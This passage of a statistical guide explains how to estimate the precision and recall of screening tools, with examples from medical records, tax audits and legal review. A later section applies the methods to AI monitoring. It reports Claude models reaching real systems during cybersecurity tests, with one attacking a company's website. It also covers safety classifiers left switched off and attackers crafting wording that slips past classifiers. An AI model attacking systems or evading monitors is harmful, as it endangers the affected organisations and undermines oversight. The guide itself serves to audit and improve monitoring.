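| 9,500 | 32 | 52% to 68% | 1,900,000 |
| 23,750 | 80 | 56% to 65% | 4,750,000 |

Estimating precision requires a much smaller sample. A random sample of 1,000 flags would give an apparent precision of 9.6%, with an interval from about 8% to 11%.

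The eight finds in the sample of 2,375 are worth 40,000, so the sample costs a net 435,000. That is almost a third of the 1,400,000 the organisation gains from checking flagged cases. An organisation that can't afford this every year could check 50 unflagged cases a month and combine the results after four years, if the tool and the cases it screens change little in that time.

Many problems can remain among unflagged cases even when staff find none in a small random sample. If 1% of unflagged cases had a problem that the check would detect, staff would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in a random sample of 300. That result is therefore compatible with around 950 missed problems and a recall as low as 34%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the problem rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. In the example, where the true recall is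 60%, staff would find no problems in more than a third of such samples.

### Planning a sample of medical records

In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) developed a design for validating algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a particular disease or outcome. Clinicians verify cases by reading the charts of all flagged patients and a random sample of the others.

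Write *U* for the number of unflagged patients, *m* for the number of charts sampled from them, *c* for the missed cases found in that sample and *a* for the confirmed cases among flagged patients. The estimates are

missed cases = *U* × *c* ÷ *m*

recall = *a* ÷ (*a* + missed cases)

The variance of the first estimate, with *p* for *c* ÷ *m*, is

*U*² × (1 − *m* ÷ *U*) × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*m* − 1)

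The factor 1 − *m* ÷ *U* reduces the variance as the sample covers more of the unflagged patients, and it reaches zero when clinicians have read every chart. The standard error of recall is the standard error of the missed cases multiplied by *a* ÷ (*a* + missed cases)². In the running example, the standard error is 112 for missed cases and 8.4 percentage points for recall. Tang and colleagues calculate the interval for recall on the log-odds scale, which keeps it between 0% and 100%. In the example, it runs from 43% to 75%, slightly narrower than the exact interval above.

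Investigators can also use these formulas to choose the sample size before reviewing any charts. The algorithm usually gives each patient a probability of having the outcome, and the sum of these probabilities for the unflagged patients is a first guess at how many cases it missed. Using this guess, the investigators calculate the expected width of the interval for several sample sizes, then choose the smallest sample that gives a narrow enough interval. The guess will be poor if the algorithm's probabilities are poor, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with other guesses.

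Tang and colleagues add an optional second stage for algorithms whose scores indicate where missed cases are likely to be. Clinicians first read a small random sample of charts. The analyst then divides the unflagged patients into groups by score, estimates the rate of missed cases in each group, and assigns the remaining charts by Neyman allocation, in proportion to the group's size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is now the group's rate of missed cases. Clinicians use this allocation only if it should reduce the variance enough to justify the extra work. Otherwise they continue to choose charts at random.

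The gain can be substantial if the scores are informative. Suppose the highest-scoring 9,500 unflagged cases in the running example contain 250 of the 400 missed problems. With 2,375 checks, Neyman allocation assigns about 710 to this group and 1,665 to the other 85,500 cases. The estimate of recall is as precise as one from about 3,450 checks chosen at random from all unflagged cases. Each checked case has a weight of about 13 in the first group and 51 in the second, so leaving out the weights would badly distort the result.

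Tang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in simulated populations of 3,000 patients, covering 162 scenarios with 2,000 repetitions each. When missed cases were strongly concentrated among high-scoring patients, the second stage reduced the typical error by about 4%. Weighting had a much larger effect. An analysis that ignored how clinicians chose the charts overestimated recall by 13 percentage points on average and underestimated specificity by 38, while the weighted estimates of recall were about half a point too high. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 94% to 96% of repetitions.

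### A test on 3,336 breast cancer patients

Tang and colleagues also tested the design on an algorithm called RECUR, which uses diagnosis, procedure and treatment codes to detect the return of breast cancer. Four reviewers read the charts of all 3,336 eligible patients at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Because this review established every patient's status, the researchers could draw 500 random samples and compare the estimate from each with the true value.

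| | Within 3 years | Within 4 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with enough follow-up | 2,503 | 2,051 | 1,649 |
| Patients with a recurrence | 108 | 136 | 156 |
| Unflagged charts sampled | 125 | 150 | 175 |
| True precision | 50.0% | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| True recall | 63.0% | 64.7% | 67.9% |
| Average estimate of recall | 65.5% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| 95% range of estimates | 45% to 87% | 49% to 94% | 56% to 85% |

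The estimates were nearly right on average, but a single sample could be far off. At three years, the algorithm had missed 40 recurrences among about 2,370 unflagged patients, so a sample of 125 would contain about two of them. Choosing charts by risk didn't reliably help. Even choosing them with perfect knowledge of where the missed cases were would have reduced the variance by no more than about a fifth.

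The method assumes that chart review is never wrong. Reviewers in the Duke study looked for a recurrence that a cancer specialist or surgeon had documented in the clinic notes. If a patient received treatment for a recurrence elsewhere, it might not appear in either the codes or the notes. The algorithm and the reviewers would then miss the same patient, and the estimated recall would be too high. The "true" values in the table have the same weakness, because they come from the same reviews.

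### Random tax audits

The IRS has audited random samples of individual tax returns since tax year 2001 under its National Research Program. It groups returns by characteristics such as reported income and self-employment, then draws at random from each group. Examiners record every adjustment, however small and whether it favours the taxpayer or the government, because one sampled return can represent thousands of others, according to the IRS's *National Research Program Overview* (2023). The manual describes audits with no adjustments as "just as important as cases with large adjustments", since the IRS needs data on accurate returns to develop the formula that selects returns for ordinary audits.

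The program samples from all returns, whatever their score, unlike the design in the example. An organisation that did this with the same 7,375 checks would examine about 369 flagged cases and 7,006 unflagged ones. It could estimate recall somewhat more precisely, because it would check almost three times as many unflagged cases. But it would confirm about 59 problems instead of 488, and the interval for apparent precision would extend about three percentage points either side of 9.6%.

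Random audits are expensive for the IRS. Of the 46,007 returns in the first sample, it selected 89.3% for a field audit. It has since cut the annual sample to about 4,000, citing declining resources, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). As a result, the sample now includes fewer than 500 returns a year that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for low-paid workers, down from more than 2,500. For a simple random sample, a cut from 2,500 to 500 would more than double the margin of error.

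The audits also burden taxpayers who have given the agency no reason to suspect them. They may have to pay a representative, collect documents and live with the stress. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) recommends paying those whose audits end without a change, unless they committed fraud. This would make the cost of these audits visible in the agency's budget, but it could also lead the agency to shrink the sample further.

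For tax year 2019, the IRS began testing a different way to choose returns. A machine-learning model scores each return, and the agency draws two samples. The first has 1,500 returns, and every return has a chance of being selected for it. The second has 2,500 returns that the IRS chooses because they are likely to lead to a large change in tax. Auditing the second sample may find more tax, but weighting can't make that sample represent returns that had no chance of selection.

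Even a well-designed sample depends on the software that draws it. After a news report in 2022 questioned whether the IRS's National Research Program had selected certain taxpayers at random, the commissioner and members of Congress asked for the review in TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022). Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *TIGTA finds IRS audit selection process flawed but not politically motivated* (2022), a law firm's summary, reports that the reviewers found no misconduct but did find a programming error, apparently dating from 2010, that had impaired the random selection. An organisation can guard against such errors by saving the list of eligible cases, the code and the random seed, so that someone else can repeat the draw.

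The results also arrive slowly. The IRS published its estimate of unpaid tax for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. The estimate for 2023 was due in autumn 2025, but the administration has held it up, according to a New York Times report summarised in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026). Examiners may also be harder to find for the program, because the agency lost almost 10,000 audit and collection staff between fiscal year 2024 and January 2026, according to *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (CBS News, 2026).

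### Elusion tests in legal document review

In a lawsuit, one side may have to search a large collection of documents for those relevant to the case. Software ranks the documents, and lawyers read only the ones most likely to be relevant. To estimate how much they missed, they can read a random sample of the rest. This is called an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a guide to the company's review software, calls this rate the "error rate of the discard pile".

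A low elusion rate can be misleading. In the example, staff confirm a problem in eight of the 2,375 sampled cases, a rate of 0.34%, although the tool misses 40% of all problems. A tool that flagged nothing would leave all 1,000 problems among the unflagged cases, and the same verifier would confirm a problem in 0.8% of them, which is only a little worse. The rate is low mainly because problems are rare, so lawyers need the recall estimate as well.

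Reviewers sometimes skip a document in the sample because they can't open it or can't decide. Relativity's software counts a skipped document from the discard pile as relevant, to avoid making the review look better than it was. If staff in the example skipped ten of the 2,367 cases without a confirmed problem, the software would count 18 relevant cases instead of eight, and estimated recall would fall from 60% to 40%. It may be worth spending several hours on each difficult case rather than skipping it.

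The software also assumes that the lawyers' decisions are correct. Suppose the cases in the example are documents, and the lawyers read everything the tool flags. They recognise 480 of the 1,000 relevant documents, so the whole review finds 48% of them. An elusion test would report 60%, because the lawyers miss the same share of relevant documents among the flagged and the unflagged ones, and these errors cancel out. The 60% is correct for the tool alone, but the other side in the lawsuit cares about the 48% that the whole review found.

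Reading a document usually takes far less time than auditing a tax return. If one lawyer read 50 documents an hour, 2,375 documents would take about six working days.

### Blind second checks and capture-recapture

Checking a random sample of the unchecked cases can show roughly how many problems the verifier would confirm in them, but not how many the verifier would overlook. One way to estimate the number overlooked is to give some cases to a second verifier who sees neither the flag nor the first verdict.

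Suppose two verifiers independently check the same 1,250 random flags, which contain 150 real problems. Each confirms 120 problems, including 96 that both confirm. The first verifier found 96 of the second's 120 problems, or 80%, which estimates the first verifier's sensitivity. Dividing the first verifier's 120 confirmed problems by 80% gives an estimated 150 real problems among the 1,250 flags, a precision of 12%. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

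The calculation assumes that the two verifiers' misses are unrelated, but some problems are hard for any verifier to find. Suppose that 125 of the 150 problems are easy, with a 90% chance that each verifier finds them, and 25 are hard, with a 30% chance. Each verifier still confirms 120, but the number confirmed by both rises to between 103 and 104, and the estimate falls to about 139 problems. The estimate also leaves out any problem that no verifier can detect. Using two different kinds of check, such as a phone call and a review of the merchant's records, makes shared misses less likely.

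Wrong confirmations cause an error in the other direction. If each verifier also confirmed 2% of the 1,100 sound cases, they would rarely confirm the same ones. Each would have 142 confirmed results, with an overlap of about 96, and the estimate would be 209 problems.

A second verifier should recheck some confirmed results as well as null ones, because rechecking null results can only raise apparent precision. Organisations often recheck only the null results because they worry about misses there. The second verifier described earlier, who finds 96 more problems among the 4,520 null results, would raise apparent precision from 9.6% to 11.5%. If that verifier also wrongly confirmed problems in 2% of the sound cases, apparent precision would rise to 13.3%, above the true 12%.

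Capture-recapture can estimate recall without any random checks if two separate signals reveal problems. In the example, complaints lead staff to 240 confirmed problems, of which the tool had flagged 160. That suggests a recall of 67%, slightly above the true 60%, because customers complained about a third of the flagged problems but only a quarter of the unflagged ones. Nobody could learn of this difference from the organisation's records. If customers mostly noticed a kind of fraud that the tool wasn't built to detect, the estimate would be far too low.

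### When nobody can check a case twice

To account for what its examiners miss, the IRS compares the results of different examiners on similar returns and estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found in each. It doesn't test examiners with second audits because officials say it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. The comparison method, called detection controlled estimation, generally requires an examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income. It raises the estimate of tax that individuals failed to report in 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so about half of the total is tax that no examiner detected.

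IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether the estimate is too high or too low. If all examiners overlook the same scheme, the estimate will be too low, because even the best examiner misses it. If some examiners find errors that aren't there, the method may treat them as the most skilled and raise everyone else's results to match. In the running example, if the best verifier found 80% of problems, the estimate would be 9.6%, below the true precision of 12%.

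A pilot project gave some evidence that examiners overlook different things. Two groups independently reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million and chose issues to investigate. The specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different issues from the examiners who normally do the random audits. Applying capture-recapture to such a small overlap would imply that each group had missed a great deal. But the groups may specialise in different issues, in which case the calculation would exaggerate the number missed. The pilot also compared the issues before either group had established that any of them were errors.

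### Expert panels and latent class models

A panel can make fewer mistakes than one verifier. Suppose three experts each find 80% of problems and wrongly confirm a problem in 2% of sound cases, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the panel finds 89.6% of problems and wrongly confirms one in about 0.1% of sound cases. Apparent precision in the example would be 10.9%. But if all three overlook the same problems, the panel is no better than one expert and costs three times as much.

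The experts should record their verdicts before they discuss a case, because a confident colleague can persuade the others, leaving one independent opinion instead of three. They also shouldn't see the tool's flag, which could sway them as the cytology results swayed the colposcopy specialists.

Latent class models use the individual verdicts without assuming that the majority is correct. The analyst treats the true state of each case as unknown and looks for the precision and error rates that best explain how often each combination of verdicts occurs. Whether these can be estimated depends on the number of verifiers. Two verifiers produce four combinations, which provide three independent numbers because the total is known. That is too few for the five unknowns, which are the precision and each verifier's sensitivity and specificity. Three verifiers provide seven numbers for seven unknowns,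 which is just enough but leaves none for testing the model. Four verifiers provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns.

Two verifiers can also be enough if they both check two groups of flags with different precision, such as high-scoring and low-scoring ones. This gives six numbers for estimating six unknowns. Each verifier must then have the same error rates in both groups, which is doubtful because high-scoring sound cases may look more like real problems.

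The standard model assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent once the true state of the case is known. Suppose 100 sound cases among the 5,000 flags look so much like fraud that every verifier confirms them. The model treats agreement as evidence of a real problem, so it will tend to count these cases as real and estimate precision at near 14%. Researchers can allow for some shared errors, but each allowance adds an unknown and so requires more verifiers or another assumption. Very different models can also fit the same verdicts equally well, so a good fit doesn't prove that the estimate is right.

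### Ranges when no single estimate is credible

An organisation with no good estimate of its verifier's errors can still calculate precision for each plausible error rate. Suppose the managers in the example trust the confirmed results but can say only that staff find between 60% and 95% of problems. Then the 480 confirmed results imply between 505 and 800 real problems among the flags, so precision is between 10.1% and 16%.

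Recall has a wider range, because sensitivity may differ between flagged and unflagged cases. If sensitivity can range from 60% to 95% in each group, the recall estimated from the sample of 2,375 is between 49% and 70%. Sampling error widens this to between 32% and 85%. That may still be enough for a decision. If a regulator requires the tool to find 90% of problems, the tool fails even under the most favourable assumptions.

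When the unchecked cases are the main source of uncertainty, the analyst can plot the area of possible values, as Alonzo describes. Arifin and Yusof call this area the test ignorance region. Adding a random sample shrinks the region, so the plot is useful for showing managers how much another thousand checks would reduce the uncertainty.

GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) takes a similar approach to undetected fraud. It estimates that the US government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, and sets out the main assumptions behind its simulations. A single figure would hide how much the estimate depends on those assumptions.

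### What each design can measure

Random sampling of unflagged cases can be combined with randomly withheld flags to measure everything at once. In the earlier example with one flag in ten hidden, staff confirmed 432 problems among the flags they saw. Weighting each by 10 ÷ 9 gives the usual 480. In the table, "yes" for precision means the analyst must still correct for the verifier's errors. "Yes" for recall requires a verifier who is equally good on flagged and unflagged cases and almost never reports a problem in a sound case.

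| Design | Precision | Recall | Incremental yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all flags, or a random sample of them | Yes | No | No |
| Check only the highest-scoring flags | Only for those flags | No | No |
| Check all flags and all complaints | Yes | Upper limit only | Yes, if customers would complain about the same cases without the tool |
| Check all flags and a random sample of unflagged cases | Yes | Yes | No |
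| Check a random sample of all cases | Yes, but less exactly | Yes | No |
| Hide some flags at random and check the rest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hide some flags at random, check the rest and sample unflagged cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |

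## Screening by AI models and of AI systems

AI developers use classifiers and language models to search conversations, software code and records of AI agents' actions for problems that people may then check. These problems can be much rarer than the 1% in the running example. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations with a chatbot involve serious misuse, and a classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% screens them all. It flags 90 of the 100 and about 10,000 others, so its precision is about 0.9%.

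The classifier's false positive rate is already 44 times lower than the rate of the tool in the running example. Half of its flags would be right only if it flagged no more than one in 111,000 harmless conversations. One person would need about 840 hours to read all of its flags at five minutes each.

A second, slower model can reduce that work by reviewing the flags first. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, people receive 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones, a precision of 45%. Recall falls from 90% to 81%. The gain in precision depends on the second model not misclassifying the same conversations as the first.

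### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a two-stage search of transcripts in 2026 after Claude had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts the total at 481 million, so the first stage flagged about 1.9%.

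The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Dividing four by 9.2 million doesn't give the exact precision, because an incident can cover several transcripts. One model, for example, attacked the same company's website in four separate runs. The first stage's precision was clearly tiny, but a web address is only a weak sign of a break-in, and this stage was meant to narrow the search.

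Recall matters more here, and the four known incidents are a very small test of it. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The test is also too easy if the search's designers chose signs to fit the incidents they already knew about.

Anthropic's first search missed an incident that even a perfect classifier would not have caught, because the list of transcripts to screen was incomplete. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the company found three incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts that it believed involved internet access, but it missed a separate batch. The fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August.

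Sometimes the software doesn't screen the cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a fault that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models generated around 133 million exchanges while the classifiers that look for biological weapons misuse were off. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the recording of flags. In a database that stores only flags, those exchanges would look the same as 133 million that a classifier had examined and passed. An organisation can tell the two apart by recording how many cases the tool screened each day as well as how many it flagged.

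Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts of ordinary users in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans were 10.6% of those appealed and 0.4% of the total. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably lower, because people have more reason to appeal a mistaken ban, though some wrongly banned users may open another account instead of appealing.

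These totals don't show how many bans began with an automated flag, how many a person reviewed beforehand, or how many of the other 11 million bans were correct. Rechecking a random sample of the bans that weren't appealed would give an estimate of the last number.

### Vulnerabilities that people checked

Anthropic also uses its models to look for security vulnerabilities in open-source software, and outside firms check some of the findings. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, shown below as of 2 November 2026.

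| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms reviewed only 17% of the candidate findings and judged 94.2% of those valid. Precision would be 16% if none of the others were valid and 99% if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but the reviewed findings may differ from the rest because Anthropic gives priority to the more severe ones.

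By May, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical in severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them, judged 90.6% valid and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. The company applied the 62.4% to all 6,202, including the unchecked findings, and expected nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. Without the assumption that unchecked findings resemble checked ones, the number could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

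A "valid" finding also may not be new or useful. Anthropic's count includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because the program rarely runs the affected code. Flagging a bug that was already reported is correct, but it adds nothing to the incremental yield.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, questions the success rate, which was then 91.4%. Anthropic's public ledger listed 2,736 findings at the time, of which 202 had been fixed and 245 withdrawn. Comparing fixed with withdrawn findings may make the tool look worse than it is, because most of the other findings were still waiting for a fix. Even if all the withdrawn findings were false, they would be only 9% of the ledger.

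Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more convincing. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. He also found that maintainers had patched 18 vulnerabilities before Anthropic reported them.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of the code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, that reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, which it rated low in severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

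One correct finding out of five is compatible with a precision anywhere from under 1% to 72%. It was also unusually hard to find problems in curl's code, because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, leaving fewer problems for later checks to find.

The measured precision also depends on what counts as a problem. Of the five findings, one was right (20%) if only vulnerabilities count, and two were (40%) if any bug counts. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that the AI did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg reports barely any false positives among them. A similar difference in definitions may explain part of the gap between curl's result and Anthropic's 94.2%, because Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if it falls outside the risks a project tries to protect against.

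### Flagging bad test questions by frequent failure

An AI model's failures can flag test problems that may be flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems for testing AI models. A model reads the description of a bug in a real program and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes a set of hidden tests. If capable models keep failing a problem, it may be very hard, or the tests may reject correct answers.

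OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they found. The audit found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In one of them, the tests required a function with a specific name that wasn't in the problem description.

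Frequent failure, used as a flag for flawed problems, has an apparent precision of 59.4%. Its recall is unknown because the audit didn't cover the 362 unflagged problems. Recall would be 82% if 5% of those have flaws, but only 53% if 20% do.

Earlier checks don't settle whether the problems are flawed. When OpenAI created the set in 2024, it had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with such flaws, and it kept 500. If the later audit is right, that review wrongly cleared at least 82 of the 500. If the engineers in the audit knew that a strong model kept failing these problems, they may have looked harder or been readier to blame the tests.

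Looking for problems that models often fail doesn't reveal every kind of flaw. Models seldom fail tests that are too lenient, because those tests let wrong answers pass. A model can also pass an unfair test because it saw the answer in training. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a detail that the description left out, and the model recalled it from the program's release notes. Flagging the problems that such a model fails would miss some of those with the least fair tests.

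### AI models as verifiers

OpenAI recommended a newer set of problems, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too, this time using AI for some of the checking. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 problems. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the surrounding code then investigated each flagged problem several times, and a researcher made the final judgement from their summaries. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each of the 286.

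The agents and the researcher found 200 broken problems, and the engineers found 249, so the filter's apparent precision was 70% by the first count and 87% by the second. If the engineers were right and their 249 problems included all 200 found by the agents and the researcher, the agents' review had a sensitivity of 80%. But the engineers may have been too strict. The largest difference concerned lenient tests, which the engineers named as the most common issue in 9.4% of all the problems, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

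OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole set is broken, but both reviews covered only flagged problems. If the engineers' verdicts are right and 10% of the other 445 problems are also broken, 40% of the whole set is broken.

An AI verifier inflates apparent precision more when it makes the same mistakes as the tool whose flags it checks. In the running example, a verifier that finds 80% of real problems but wrongly confirms 5% of the false flags gives an apparent precision of 14%, as calculated earlier. A verifier that is misled by the same details as the flagging tool might wrongly confirm 20% of the false flags, or 880 of them. Apparent precision would then be 27%, more than double the true 12%.

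In the scan of curl, the AI may have repeated its own mistakes when it checked its findings. The scan's methodology note describes AI subagents that read the files and a main session that re-checked every candidate against the source code. The AI judged all five vulnerabilities to be real, but the maintainers accepted only one. A model that didn't consider curl's documentation when it raised a flag could easily make the same mistake when checking it.

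A majority vote over ten runs of one model won't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. A different model may help, although two models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Giving the verifier new evidence is often better. For example, OpenAI's agents could run the tests instead of only rereading a description.

An organisation should measure the verifier's specificity on cases the tool wrongly flagged, because a random sample of sound cases would include few misleading ones.

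Shared mistakes also distort estimates of recall. In the earlier random sample of 2,375 unflagged cases, ten had a real problem. An AI verifier that overlooks the same kinds of problem as the tool might find only two of the ten. Each would represent 40 cases, so the organisation would estimate 80 missed problems and a recall of 86% instead of 60%.

### Combining many model verdicts with a few human ones

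Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that can produce an unbiased estimate from an unreliable AI verifier's judgments if people check a random sample of the same cases. It uses the human checks to measure the verifier's average error, then subtracts that error from the estimate.

Suppose an AI verifier gives a verdict on all 5,000 flags, and staff check 500 of them at random. Let *M* be 1 if the model confirms a problem and 0 if it doesn't, and let *H* be the same for staff. The estimate is

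average of *M* over all 5,000 flags + average of (*H* − *M*) over the 500

With the verifier that wrongly confirms 20% of false flags, the first average is 27.2%. In the sample of 500, the model confirms about 136 problems and staff confirm 48, so the second average is (48 − 136) ÷ 500, or −17.6%. The sum is 9.6%, the apparent precision staff would find by checking every flag. The method removes only the model's errors, so the analyst still has to correct for the problems staff miss to get the true precision of 12%.

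Whether the model makes the estimate more precise depends on how often it agrees with staff. In the second and third rows of the table, the model and staff are assumed to miss problems independently.

| Model verdicts used | Average of *M* | Correction | Estimate and 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the 500 human checks | | | 9.6% ± 2.5 points |
| Wrongly confirms 20% of false flags | 27.2% | −17.6 points | 9.6% ± 3.6 points |
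| Wrongly confirms 5% of false flags | 14.0% | −4.4 points | 9.6% ± 2.4 points |
| Disagrees with staff on 2% of flags, equally in both directions | 9.6% | 0 | 9.6% ± 1.2 points |

The worst model makes the estimate less precise than the human checks alone, because the correction varies a lot from sample to sample. The best model halves the margin of error, which would otherwise take more than three times as many human checks.

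An analyst can limit how much a poor model widens the margin by multiplying *M* by a number between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. For the worst model in the table, the best multiplier is about a quarter, which reduces the margin from 3.6 points to 2.3. The analyst can estimate the multiplier from the human sample.

The 500 cases have to be a random sample, or the analyst has to weight them according to their chance of selection. If staff check only the flags on which the model seems unsure, they don't learn how often it is wrong when it seems confident.

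### Planting cases to measure recall

Random samples can't measure recall when problems are extremely rare. The chatbot classifier at the start of this section misses ten conversations among 9.99 million unflagged ones. Even a random sample of 100,000 unflagged conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of containing any of the ten it missed.

The organisation can instead plant known problems and count how many the tool flags, as researchers did when they inserted mistakes into scientific papers. If it plants 200 conversations and the classifier flags 180, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 94%. If reviewers then check the planted cases without knowing they were planted, the test also measures verifier sensitivity. The analyst has to remove the planted cases before calculating precision. Otherwise the 180 planted cases would be counted with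 the 90 real problems the tool flagged, raising precision from 0.9% to 2.6%.

The interval accounts only for random variation, and the larger risk is that planted cases are easier to detect than real ones. Suppose the classifier flags 97% of obvious misuse and 27% of disguised misuse, and 180 of the 200 planted conversations are obvious. Its recall on the planted conversations is then 90%. If half of the real misuse is disguised, its recall on real misuse is 62%.

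People who write planted cases tend to think of misuse they already know, while a real attacker may spend weeks finding wording that gets past the classifier. If a language model writes the cases, they may share a style that a related model recognises. Copying confirmed cases makes the test more realistic but also makes the tool look better than it is, because the tool caught most of those cases. In the example above, obvious misuse would make up 78% of the correct flags but only half of all real misuse.

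An analyst can report recall separately for each kind of planted case, which at least shows where the tool is weak. Combining these figures into an overall recall still requires knowing how common each kind is among real cases, including those nobody has found.

Planted cases are better at revealing that a tool isn't running. A test request about biological weapons, sent through the platform that Anthropic's contractors used, would have produced no flag and could have exposed the fault within days. The test has to enter the system at the same point as real cases. Adding a planted break-in to the 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic first searched would have tested the search, but not whether the list of transcripts was complete.
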